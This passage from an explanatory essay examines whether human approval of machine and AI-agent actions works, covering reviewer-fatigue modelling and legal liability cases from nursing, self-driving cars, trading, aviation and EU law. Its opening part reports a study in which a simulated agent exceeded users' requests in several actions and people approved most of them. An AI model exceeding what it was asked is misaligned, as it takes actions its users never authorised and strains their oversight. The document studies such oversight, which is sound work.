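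Turan ran the simulation on 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, many of them deliberately hard to judge. For every capacity he tried, sending everything was worse than sending about two-thirds:

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Danger let through at the best share | Danger let through when everything is sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
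| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In the model, this result depends on two conditions besides reviewer fatigue. First, the program must score actions better than chance. Otherwise, sending more of them for review would always help, because even an exhausted reviewer stops a fifth of the dangerous actions they see, and an unreviewed action is never stopped. Second, the reviewer must be unable to deal with the riskiest actions first. If they could, sending more would do no harm. An agent at work proposes actions in the order it needs them, so routine requests use up the reviewer's attention before the dangerous one arrives.

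Nobody has measured the curve this argument depends on. Turan assumed its shape and says his result follows directly from that assumption, so it is not a finding about real people. He also labelled the actions himself, and about two-thirds of them counted as dangerous, a far higher share than in ordinary work. The model therefore leaves out the effect on reviewers of dangerous actions being rare, which might strengthen the case for sending them fewer actions. In the example above, sending 40 actions instead of 100 raises the share of dangerous ones in the queue from 10% to 22.5%, which gives the reviewer more reason to look closely.

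A more serious problem is that the simulated reviewer starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous actions early in a session. Suppose, for simplicity, that a reviewer catches 17% in the first 50 requests and 5% after that. Sending 40 of the 100 actions would then let through about 8.5 of the ten dangerous ones, compared with about 8.9 when sending all 100. Sending fewer requests helps only slightly when the reviewer was barely checking at the start, because it works by preserving the attention they began with.

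An experiment in which people received fewer prompts also warns against expecting too much from the number alone. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without a professional software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. In seven of them the agent went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or rejected every action, while another first set standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. For each category they could choose to allow such actions, forbid them or have the agent ask each time. (In a third group, a model reviewed the actions.)

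The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11. But the people who set them blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with about 60% for those who judged every action separately, a difference of 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the excessive actions still reached them as prompts. Of the 148 excessive actions that went through in this group, people had approved 133 when prompted.

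This is consistent with the capacity model, because 18 requests in a day are too few to tire a reviewer who can handle 25. It also shows that people can approve more bad actions while answering fewer prompts. Perhaps they felt they had already dealt with the risk by setting the rules, but Yan compared whole designs that differed in several ways, so the experiment cannot identify the cause.

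## Who is held liable when a junior employee triggers the harm?

If reviewers let some dangerous actions through, an employee will eventually approve one that hurts somebody. The victims may want compensation, and a prosecutor or regulator may want to punish someone. Courts treat these as separate matters, so an employee can be punished while the employer or its insurer pays the victims.

### Five routes to liability

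Legal systems differ in detail, but most have some version of these:

| Route | What the accuser must show | Whom it usually reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Vicarious liability | An employee committed a civil wrong, such as negligence, in the course of their work | The employer, even one that did nothing wrong itself |
| Criminal negligence | A person departed grossly from reasonable care and caused a death or injury | The person closest to the harm |
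| Professional discipline | A licence holder fell short of the profession's standards | Nurses, doctors, pilots and other licensed staff |
| Regulatory penalty | A firm broke its regulator's rules, for example on internal controls | The firm, and sometimes a senior manager |
| Product liability | A defective product caused the harm | The manufacturer |

An employer's vicarious liability depends on how closely the employee's wrong is connected to the job. A trader who types a number into the wrong box is plainly doing the job. In 2020, the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not vicariously liable for an employee who had published the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues, because he was pursuing a private vendetta.

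The employee is also liable, but victims generally sue the employer because it has money or insurance. English law lets the employer recover the damages from the employee. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), a lorry driver who had reversed into his father had to reimburse his employer for the damages it had paid. The employer's insurer had brought the claim in the employer's name, and British insurers later agreed not to pursue such claims except in cases of collusion or wilful misconduct.

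An employee who approves a machine's recommendation is not negligent if a reasonable employee would also have accepted it. There is then no wrong for which the employer could be vicariously liable. The victim has to prove either that the employer itself was careless, perhaps because it gave the employee a screen that left out the important facts, or that the machine was defective.

Criminal negligence requires more than ordinary carelessness. In Tennessee and Arizona, people are criminally negligent if they fail to perceive a substantial and unjustifiable risk and that failure is a gross deviation from the care a reasonable person would take. People are reckless if they know about such a risk and disregard it. Under either standard, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt what the defendant did and what the defendant knew or should have noticed. This is easier to prove against the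 person who pressed the button than against a manager who made one of several contributing decisions months earlier.

Regulators have an easier task with firms because they can show that a firm's controls were inadequate without working out which employee was careless, as they did when they fined Citigroup. British financial regulators can also penalise senior managers who failed to take reasonable steps in the area they ran. After a failed computer migration in 2018 locked TSB customers out of their accounts, regulators fined the bank £48.65 million and its former chief information officer £81,620.

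### The nurse and the medicine cabinet

On December 26, 2017, RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, went to a computerised medicine cabinet to fetch Versed, a sedative. Her patient, 75-year-old Charlene Murphey, was anxious about a scan. A pharmacist had approved the order ten minutes earlier, but Vaught did not find the drug under Murphey's name. She switched to the cabinet's override mode, which releases drugs without a pharmacist's review, typed "VE" and chose the first result.

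Versed is a brand name, and the cabinet listed drugs by generic name, so the first result was vecuronium. Vecuronium paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing. The cabinet displayed a warning that overrides were for urgent orders. Vaught, who was talking to a trainee as she searched, took the vial.

Versed is a liquid and vecuronium is a powder. Vaught turned the vial over to read the mixing instructions but, by her own account, did not check the name again. She injected the drug and left without monitoring the patient. Colleagues called an emergency half an hour after she had taken the vial from the cabinet, and Murphey died the next day.

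In March 2022 a jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. Prosecutors had charged her with reckless homicide, so the jury evidently was not persuaded that she knew of the risk and ignored it. KFF Health News' *No Prison Time for Tennessee Nurse Convicted of Fatal Drug Error* reports that she faced up to eight years in prison. Judge Jennifer Smith instead gave her three years' probation with judicial diversion, so the court would expunge her conviction if she completed probation.

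At the trial, prosecutors argued that Vaught had circumvented a safeguard by using the override. This was one of their weaker points. Other nurses told KFF Health News that many hospitals use overrides routinely to get drugs quickly, and a practice that careful nurses follow every day is hardly a gross deviation from reasonable care. Her failure to read the name on the vial is harder to defend, since reading it would have taken a second and the cabinet did not prevent her from doing so.

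The hospital had made the mistake easier. It listed vecuronium as a high-alert medication, yet PSQH's *Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider* notes that the hospital had no specific precautions to stop staff from removing such a drug by override. Its policies did not explain how to monitor a patient after giving such a drug, and the scanning department had no barcode system to check the drug against the order. Federal inspectors also found that the hospital had failed to report the death to the state health department as a medication error.

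Prosecutors did not charge the hospital, which settled privately with Murphey's family. The hospital faced its most serious public threat from the federal agency that runs Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans. The agency warned that it would end the hospital's Medicare agreement on December 9, 2018, unless the hospital corrected its deficiencies, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS threatens to terminate Vanderbilt's Medicare contract after fatal medication error*. The agency accepted a plan of correction on November 29, according to Nashville Medical News' *Vanderbilt Comments on Patient Error, CMS Corrective Action Plan* (2018).

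Vaught had already lost her job. Tennessee health officials first decided not to discipline her but later reversed that decision, and in 2021 the state's nursing board voted unanimously to revoke her licence, The Hospitalist reports. She was also criminally convicted for the same error, while the hospital paid a settlement and rewrote its procedures.

The threat to the hospital probably did more than the prosecution to prevent a repeat, because the hospital controlled the cabinet. The hospital took vecuronium off the list of drugs available by override. The prosecution's effect on other nurses is less certain. Theresa Collins, a nurse from Georgia, told KFF Health News that she would no longer override for anything beyond basic saline, even if it delayed care. If many nurses did the same, some patients would wait too long for urgent drugs.

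### The test driver and her employer

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to supervise the car and take over in an emergency.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds before the crash. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard if braking could only make a crash less severe, and relied on the driver, Vasquez, to step in. She had looked down about six seconds before the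 impact and looked up about one second before it.

Phone records showed a television programme was streaming on her personal phone, and the NTSB concluded that the phone had distracted her. Her lawyers said the programme was only playing in the background and that she was looking at work messages on another phone. If they were right, she was still looking away from the road, but partly because of her job.

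The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing causes. Uber had switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. It had also removed the second employee who used to ride in each test car, and it rarely checked the recordings it made of its drivers.

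Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019) quotes the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, who called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not put safety first. This is compatible with the finding about Vasquez, since she could have prevented the crash even though Uber had made it likely that some driver would eventually fail to prevent one.

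Prosecutors considered Uber's criminal liability separately from that of the person in the driver's seat. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber, so it passed the case to Sheila Polk (2019), the chief prosecutor of another Arizona county. In a one-page letter, she found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" but gave no reasons. Ruling out charges against Uber removed the local office's conflict of interest, so she returned the case to it. She also thought the video of the collision probably did not accurately show what happened, and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

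Local prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Endangerment in Arizona means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk, so the plea implied more awareness of the danger than the original charge did, but it did not hold her criminally responsible for the death.

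Uber's own liability was financial. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* notes that the company settled quickly with Herzberg's family, while Vasquez's case remained unresolved for five years. The NTSB's criticism could not have been used as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, because federal law bars such use of its reports. The rule is meant to keep accident investigation separate from blame, but it means that a damning official account of a company's safety culture may have no direct legal consequence.

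### Two firms share a loss

In the Mizuho case, each firm accused the other. On December 8, 2005, an employee of Mizuho Securities meant to sell one share of the staffing company J-Com for ¥610,000 but entered an order to sell 610,000 shares for ¥1 each. J-Com had only 14,500 shares. Senzu (2013), in *The Legal Responsibilities of the Stock Exchange to Participants*, sets out what followed:

| Time | Event |
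|---|---|
| 9:27:56 | The employee dismisses a price warning by pressing Enter twice, and the order goes out |
| 9:29:21 | Mizuho tries to cancel, but a fault in the exchange's software blocks the cancellation |
| 9:29:46 | The exchange telephones Mizuho, but the call reaches a different employee |
| 9:31:29 | Sales exceed the number of J-Com shares in existence |
| 9:33:25 | Sales reach three times that number |
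| 9:35:33 | Mizuho starts buying the shares back |

Mizuho sued the Tokyo Stock Exchange for about ¥41.6 billion. The exchange relied on a clause in its rules that limited its liability to losses it caused intentionally or through gross negligence. In December 2009 the Tokyo District Court found that the exchange's staff had seen how serious the situation was and should have suspended trading by 9:35. It held that their failure to consider the consequences was gross negligence, which made the exchange liable for losses after that time.

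The court found that Mizuho had also been grossly negligent. Its employee had confused price and quantity and ignored the warning, and the firm had no adequate system for catching such a simple error. The court put 30% of the fault on Mizuho and 70% on the exchange.

Those percentages applied only to the losses after 9:35. The exchange's share was about ¥10.5 billion, so the losses being divided were

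¥10.5 billion ÷ 0.7 = ¥15 billion

Mizuho bore the remaining ¥4.5 billion and all its losses from before 9:35. The exchange was 70% at fault but paid only about a quarter of what Mizuho had claimed. The court's decision about when the exchange's duty began affected the amount owed more than its division of the blame did. If the court had applied the same split to the whole claim, the exchange would have owed about ¥29 billion.

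Senzu thought the split was too generous to Mizuho. He compared the firm to a householder who starts a fire through gross negligence and then complains that the firefighters were slow. He also found the court's reasoning about timing weak because it did not explain why the duty to suspend trading arose only when sales reached three times the number of shares in existence.

The Tokyo High Court upheld the result in July 2013. Masao Yanaga (2013), in *システム開発・運用と重過失*, a commentary on software and gross negligence, explains that the judges did not consider the software fault gross negligence because it had not been easy to avoid or find. The exchange was liable for its staff's conduct that morning. The Japan Times' *TSE 11 billion fine to Mizuho upheld* (2013) quotes the presiding judge blaming it for "failing to suspend overall stock trading promptly". The payment was compensation, although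 the headline calls it a fine.

The exchange had already paid ¥13.2 billion, including interest, in December 2009, according to Mondo Visione's *Notice Regarding Judgment in Litigation Against Tokyo Stock Exchange, Inc* (2013). The Supreme Court rejected both sides' appeals in September 2015, according to Mizuho Securities' *The Conclusion of our lawsuit against Tokyo Stock Exchange, Inc* (2015). The case, over how to divide the losses from less than ten minutes of trading, took nearly ten years. The employee who had pressed Enter was not a party to the case, and the court treated that person's carelessness as the firm's.

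### When prosecutors charge managers

Criminal liability does sometimes extend to more senior staff. On July 1, 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo plane collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people. The Swiss company Skyguide was responsible for air traffic control there. One controller was covering two workstations while his colleague rested, which managers had tolerated on night shifts for years. Because of maintenance work, the usual visual collision warning was unavailable, and controllers in Germany who saw the danger could not reach him by telephone.

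Less than a minute before the collision, the controller noticed the conflict and told the Russian crew to descend. Their on-board collision-avoidance system signalled a climb, but they obeyed the controller. The cargo crew followed their own system's instruction to descend.

In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide employees of negligent homicide and acquitted four others. Three managers received suspended prison sentences of 12 months, and a project manager received a fine. The prosecution could base its case on specific duties, because they were responsible for the staffing and the maintenance work that night. Charging a named person over a poor safety culture in general would have been much harder.

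The case is imperfect evidence that courts will hold managers responsible rather than the operator, because the controller, Peter Nielsen, was dead by then. A man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision killed him in 2004. In 2006 a German court also held that Germany had to compensate the Russian airline, because the state had not validly transferred control of its airspace to a Swiss company.

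In the Greek case, the station master and people above him are co-defendants. On February 28, 2023, a passenger train and a freight train collided head-on at Tempi, killing 57 people. The station master at Larissa, who had finished his training weeks earlier, had sent the passenger train onto the wrong track, and the two trains ran towards each other for about 12 minutes. He was alone on duty, and the line had no working system to detect the conflict and stop the trains, although Greece had signed a contract for modern signalling in 2014.

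Greek judges sent 36 people to trial, including the station master and railway officials, and scheduled the trial to open in Larissa on March 23, 2026. Some charges carry up to life imprisonment. Former ministers are not part of the main trial because, under the Greek constitution, only parliament can begin a prosecution over what they did in office. The indictment shows that prosecutors think responsibility extends well beyond the station master, but they still have to prove each defendant's part.

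### A jury's percentages

*Benavides v. Tesla* arose from a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on April 25, 2019. George McGee was driving a car Tesla had sold him, using Autopilot, which steers and controls the car's speed under the driver's supervision. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a junction at the end of the road and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

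Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame, since he had taken his eyes off the road and was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot, allowed drivers to use it on roads for which it was not designed, and done too little to make them pay attention. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami accepted part of each argument. It set the compensation for the victims' losses at $129 million, assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla:

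| | Share of fault | Compensation | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGee | 67% | $86.4 million | none | $86.4 million |
| Tesla | 33% | $42.6 million | $200 million | $242.6 million |

In Florida, each wrongdoer generally pays only for its own share of the fault. The plaintiffs could not collect McGee's $86.4 million share from Tesla, and had already settled with him for an undisclosed sum. Victims can therefore receive only part of their compensation when a driver is mostly to blame and cannot pay. Without punitive damages, which juries award to punish especially bad conduct, Tesla would have owed a third of the losses.

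Tesla and the plaintiffs also disagreed about how much Tesla owed in total. Tesla said a pre-trial agreement limited punitive damages to three times its own share of the compensatory damages, or about $128 million, which would reduce its total to roughly $170 million. The plaintiffs said the limit was three times the full $129 million in compensatory damages, which would leave the jury's figure unchanged.

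Tesla turned down an offer to settle for $60 million before the trial. It asked Judge Beth Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and she refused in February 2026. Tesla had said it would appeal. The verdict is one jury's view of one crash and does not bind other courts, and juries do not explain how they divide fault. But it shows that a manufacturer can be held liable even when a jury puts most of the fault on the human supervisor.

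### The revised European directive

The European Union adopted a revised Product Liability Directive in October 2024 to replace one from 1985. Member states have until December 9, 2026, to write it into national law, and the new rules will cover products put on the market after that date. As of early October 2026, the old rules still apply, and they will continue to cover products put on the market by then.

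The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, given how they can be expected to use it. The preamble adds that a warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe. This could matter for approval screens, because a manufacturer knows that many users will click through them. No court has yet decided whether such clicking counts as foreseeable use under the new rules.

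Complex software makes each of these points hard to prove, so the directive gives claimants some help. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant who shows that a defect or causal link is likely can also benefit from a presumption, which the manufacturer may try to rebut.

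The directive also differs from Florida law on shared fault. If a defect and another person's mistake together cause the harm, the manufacturer remains liable to the victim for the full compensation, though it may be able to recover part of it from the other person. A European claimant could therefore demand the whole amount from the manufacturer even if fault were divided as in *Benavides*. A court may reduce the award if the victim was partly to blame.

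The EU's revised Product Liability Directive does not cover many of the losses from high-leverage actions. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. Property used only for business and data used for professional purposes are excluded. A European bank that lost money on a mistaken trade, or a company whose database an AI agent deleted, would have to rely on its contracts or on other laws. The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make claims based on carelessness easier to prove, but abandoned it in 2025.

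### Just culture

Hospitals and airlines learn about many near misses only because an employee reports them, and an employee who expects punishment has good reason to keep quiet. "Just culture" is the policy of not punishing staff for honest errors while still punishing recklessness. David Marx, an engineer and lawyer, set out an influential version for American hospitals in 2001. It distinguishes three kinds of behaviour:

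- A person who makes an honest error, such as picking up the wrong vial, receives support.
- A person who has drifted into a risky shortcut without appreciating the danger receives coaching, and managers ask why the shortcut was attractive.
- A person who knowingly takes a substantial and unjustified risk faces punishment.

Under this scheme, Vaught's use of the override looks like a shortcut, and her failure to read the label looks like an honest error unless she knew the danger and chose to skip the check. The jury convicted her of negligence, which requires only that she should have noticed the risk, so criminal law can punish inattention that Marx's version would not.

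Other versions are stricter. A 2014 EU regulation on reporting aviation incidents protects staff whose conduct fits their training and experience, but makes exceptions for gross negligence and wilful violations. Someone has to decide how serious negligence must be to count as gross. The psychologist James Reason recommended testing whether a similarly qualified colleague might have done the same in the same circumstances. If so, blaming the individual will not prevent a repetition. Vaught's supporters applied a version of this test when they said, as one retired nurse told KFF Health News, "It could have been me." Their sympathy is evidence that other nurses might have used the overrides too, but weaker evidence that they might have failed to read the label.

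Protection from punishment seems to increase reporting. After Denmark introduced confidential, non-punitive reporting for air traffic controllers in 2001, reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Many of the new reports concerned minor events, and the increase does not prove that accidents became rarer. But managers cannot correct a hazard they do not know about. An employer's promise not to punish staff does not bind a prosecutor. Kentucky addressed this in 2024 with a law that gives health workers immunity from criminal charges for honest mistakes, but not for gross negligence or deliberate misconduct.

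The strongest objection is that a bereaved family may find that nobody has to answer for the death if the employee made an honest error and the employer can point to a complicated system. An employer that applies the policy to its own staff also has an interest in the result. It may call an error honest to avoid questions about its managers, or reckless to blame one employee.

Relatives of a victim can disagree about punishment. At Vaught's sentencing, Murphey's son said that his mother would not have wanted the nurse to go to prison, but that his father wanted the maximum sentence. Compensation does not satisfy someone who wants punishment, and just culture rules out punishment for honest errors. Its defenders reply that the family's other needs, such as money, an explanation and assurance that the hospital has fixed the problem, do not depend on punishing the employee.

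Vicarious liability can compensate victims without a prosecution, but only if somebody was negligent. New Zealand's public accident compensation scheme pays for injuries caused by medical treatment without requiring proof of fault, and in return patients generally cannot sue for compensatory damages. Victims of honest errors can therefore be compensated, but the hospital no longer faces the financial threat of such lawsuits, and patients lose the chance to question its managers in court.

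## Does requiring human approval secure accountability?

Courts decide who is to blame after harm has happened. Many rules try to partly settle this in advance by requiring a person to approve what a machine proposes, so that somebody has to answer for the result. That person may be a real check on the machine or just the easiest one to blame, depending on how much information and power to intervene they had.

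### The case for a named approver

Suppose a benefits office's fraud detection software recommends stopping a widow's payments because her savings have jumped. A caseworker who opens the file finds that the money is her husband's life insurance, which doesn't count under the office's rules. The software has no field for this, so a person has to notice it. The caseworker has the authority to reject the recommendation. If he approves it, the widow's lawyer can ask him why, and his employer can discipline him if he has no good answer.

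Software can't be held accountable for a decision as a person can. It can print reasons for its recommendation, but it can't be punished with a fine or dismissal. Elish agrees that this makes it reasonable to hold humans accountable, even though her idea of the moral crumple zone is the best-known criticism of how people blame operators.

Governments also require human approval because pairing an algorithm with a human seems to offer both consistency and flexibility, as Green (2021) explains in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Officials who apply fixed rules treat people alike, but they need discretion to adapt to unusual cases, and that discretion can make their decisions arbitrary.

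Having to answer for a decision might also make the approver more careful, though making pilots accountable had no significant effect in the cockpit study by Mosier and colleagues.

### What the rules require

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not cover decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly consented to.

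In 2020 guidance that Green quotes, Britain's data protection regulator said a decision does not escape Article 22 just because a human has "rubberstamped" it. Otherwise, the word "solely" would let a company avoid the rule by paying a clerk to click "approve" at the end of an automated process.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a poor score for her. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency could say it had decided nothing, while the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated. Under the ruling, a decision can count as automated even if a human gives the final approval, but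 the court did not specify how much a lender must rely on a score to "draw strongly" on it.

The United Kingdom rewrote its version of the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, the use of software to evaluate a person's characteristics. The Act lets organisations make most decisions without any human, provided they tell the people affected and let them object, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. For most decisions, the British test now determines whether these safeguards apply rather than whether a human has to take part.

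The EU's AI Act is more specific about the human's job. Article 14 requires makers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to design them so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. The design must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

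The strictest requirement covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. However, EU or national lawmakers can waive this two-person requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, and police and border forces are among the most likely users of such systems.

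The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending law that came into force on July 27 postponed them. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems used in listed areas such as recruitment and policing, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

None of these laws sets a minimum rate at which overseers must catch errors. Article 14 calls for overseers who are aware of automation bias, but awareness may not be enough. The pilots who shut down an engine because of a false fire message knew that the message alone was insufficient evidence.

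### Green's objection

Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, including laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that all share two flaws.

First, they assume that people can tell when an algorithm is wrong, and he finds that most of the research contradicts this. Police officers testing live facial recognition in London judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often depart from the scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date, but mainly to detain people whose scores supported release. They do this more often to Black defendants than to white defendants with the same score. Letting people reject an algorithm's advice can therefore add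 errors as well as remove them.

The second flaw follows from the first. If oversight does not work, a rule requiring it makes a bad system look safe and shifts the blame to the person operating it. Green's main example is the Detroit police, who arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies that supplied the technology blamed the investigators. So did the police chief, who criticized their "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" even though he had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective and the commanding officer were disciplined.

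That figure is also a reason to blame the detectives, because an officer who knows that 24 of every 25 matches are wrong has good reason to look for other evidence. But the detectives had not chosen the system, and punishing them meant that the people who had chosen it did not have to explain their decision.

Green proposes moving the burden to the institution. Before an agency uses an algorithm for important decisions, it would have to justify the choice in writing and show evidence that any human oversight it relies on is effective. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval.

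His argument has two weak points. First, he mentions a study in which child-protection staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors, so oversight sometimes works, and he gives examples of blame being shifted but doesn't measure how often this happens. Second, his remedy applies before any particular decision is made. A public hearing about fraud software would not give the widow anyone to ask about her own payments, so a good version of his scheme would still need a caseworker.

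### Approvers who could not refuse

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, reached similar conclusions. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists twelve common assumptions that the EDPS considers wrong or overoptimistic, including that a system will hand over to a human in unusual cases, that automation leaves human judgement unaffected, that explanations improve oversight, and that operators have the authority to decide. The paper offers no legal interpretation, but its examples are relevant to blame because in several of them the approver's authority was mostly nominal.

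Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could override the category, but they were overworked and had little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

Australia's Robodebt system compared welfare claimants' reported income with tax data and issued debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but performance targets rewarded them for the number they sent, and many processed notices without proper review. Cigna's doctors had a similar role, denying claims in batches.

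The EDPS also describes an experiment by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, some from a system without that design, and some received no recommendations. They were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A competent approver who is free to refuse can therefore still approve an unfair decision because it suits the employer.

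These cases weaken the argument for a named approver but do not refute it. If a Polish adviser put a jobseeker in the wrong category because a manager had banned overrides, accountability required naming the manager on the file, and the adviser's signature hid the manager's responsibility.

### The moral crumple zone

Drawing on two accidents, Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the operator of an automated system can absorb the blame to protect the technology's reputation. This reverses the role of a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

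On March 28, 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A relief valve had stuck open and was draining cooling water, but no instrument in the control room directly showed the water level. The operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full, so they concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Early headlines blamed human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant, but also wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident.

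In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots in control, and they raised the aircraft's nose when they needed to lower it. The nose was soon so high that the computer treated the sensor readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. When a pilot did lower the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned, which made the correct action seem like a mistake. The plane crashed into the ocean, killing all 228 people aboard. American news reports focused on the pilots' loss of control, and CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors.

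Elish traces part of this pattern to aviation rules. For decades, American regulations have made the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft and the final authority over its operation, even as computers took over more of the flying. Regulators certify an autopilot on the assumption that a pilot will take over when it disconnects. If it disconnects as designed and the pilot cannot cope, the autopilot has met its specification, so only the pilot is considered to have failed.

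Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software error. The press blamed the computer. The technicians could not have known about the fault, and the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced them to the manufacturer. Elish therefore expects crumple zones mainly in the first days after a highly publicised accident, when an operator is visible but the technical causes are not yet known.

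She studies public perception, mostly in America, and does not claim to describe legal liability. Whether an operator has absorbed too much blame also depends on how much they deserved, which is debatable even in her own cases. She accepts that the Air France pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover from the stall. Some of the blame they received was therefore fair, and the injustice was that too little fell on Airbus and the people who had designed the pilots' training.

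### The responsibility gap

Philosophers have worried about the opposite outcome, in which nobody deserves the blame. Andreas Matthias named this the responsibility gap in 2004. He was concerned about machines that learn from experience, whose behavior even their makers cannot predict. *The Start Button Problem* (Calderonio, 2025) quotes his explanation that "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them.

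Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in 2007. He imagined an autonomous weapon that commits a war crime and considered who might be held responsible. The programmers could not have predicted the weapon's choice and may have warned the army about this. The commander deployed the weapon but did not choose the target. Punishing the weapon makes no sense because it cannot suffer. Since a just war requires that somebody can be held responsible for such deaths, Sparrow concluded that armies should not use these weapons.

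Requiring a human to approve each target ensures that somebody chose it, but this closes the accountability gap only if the approver had enough knowledge and control to deserve the blame. Otherwise, the organisation has made the approver a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes blame they do not deserve.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that there are four gaps, which need different remedies. An approval step helps with each to a different degree:

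| Gap | What is missing | What the widow's caseworker could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Somebody who deserves blame for the harm | Himself, if he could have known of the error and prevented it |
| Moral accountability | Somebody who can explain the decision to the person it affects | His reasons for approving, though perhaps not the software's reasons for flagging her |
| Public accountability | An official who can justify the system to a public body | Very little, since his superiors chose the software |
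| Active responsibility | People who regard preventing harm as their job | One more such person, unless his presence makes the others relax |

A remedy for one gap can leave the others open. A compensation fund would repay the widow without explaining anything to her, and a caseworker who gives her a full explanation may deserve no blame.

Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap, arguing that a machine does nothing until a person starts it, so that person is responsible for what follows. Calderonio tests this argument with an imaginary car factory that runs by itself after somebody presses a start button. If the robots build the car as planned, the person who pressed the button is responsible for it. In a second version, a part is missing, and instead of stopping, the robots redesign the car to work without it. Calderonio denies that the robots decided anything, since they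 were following a program that let them adapt. But he thinks it may be too much to hold the person fully responsible for a defect they could neither foresee nor control.

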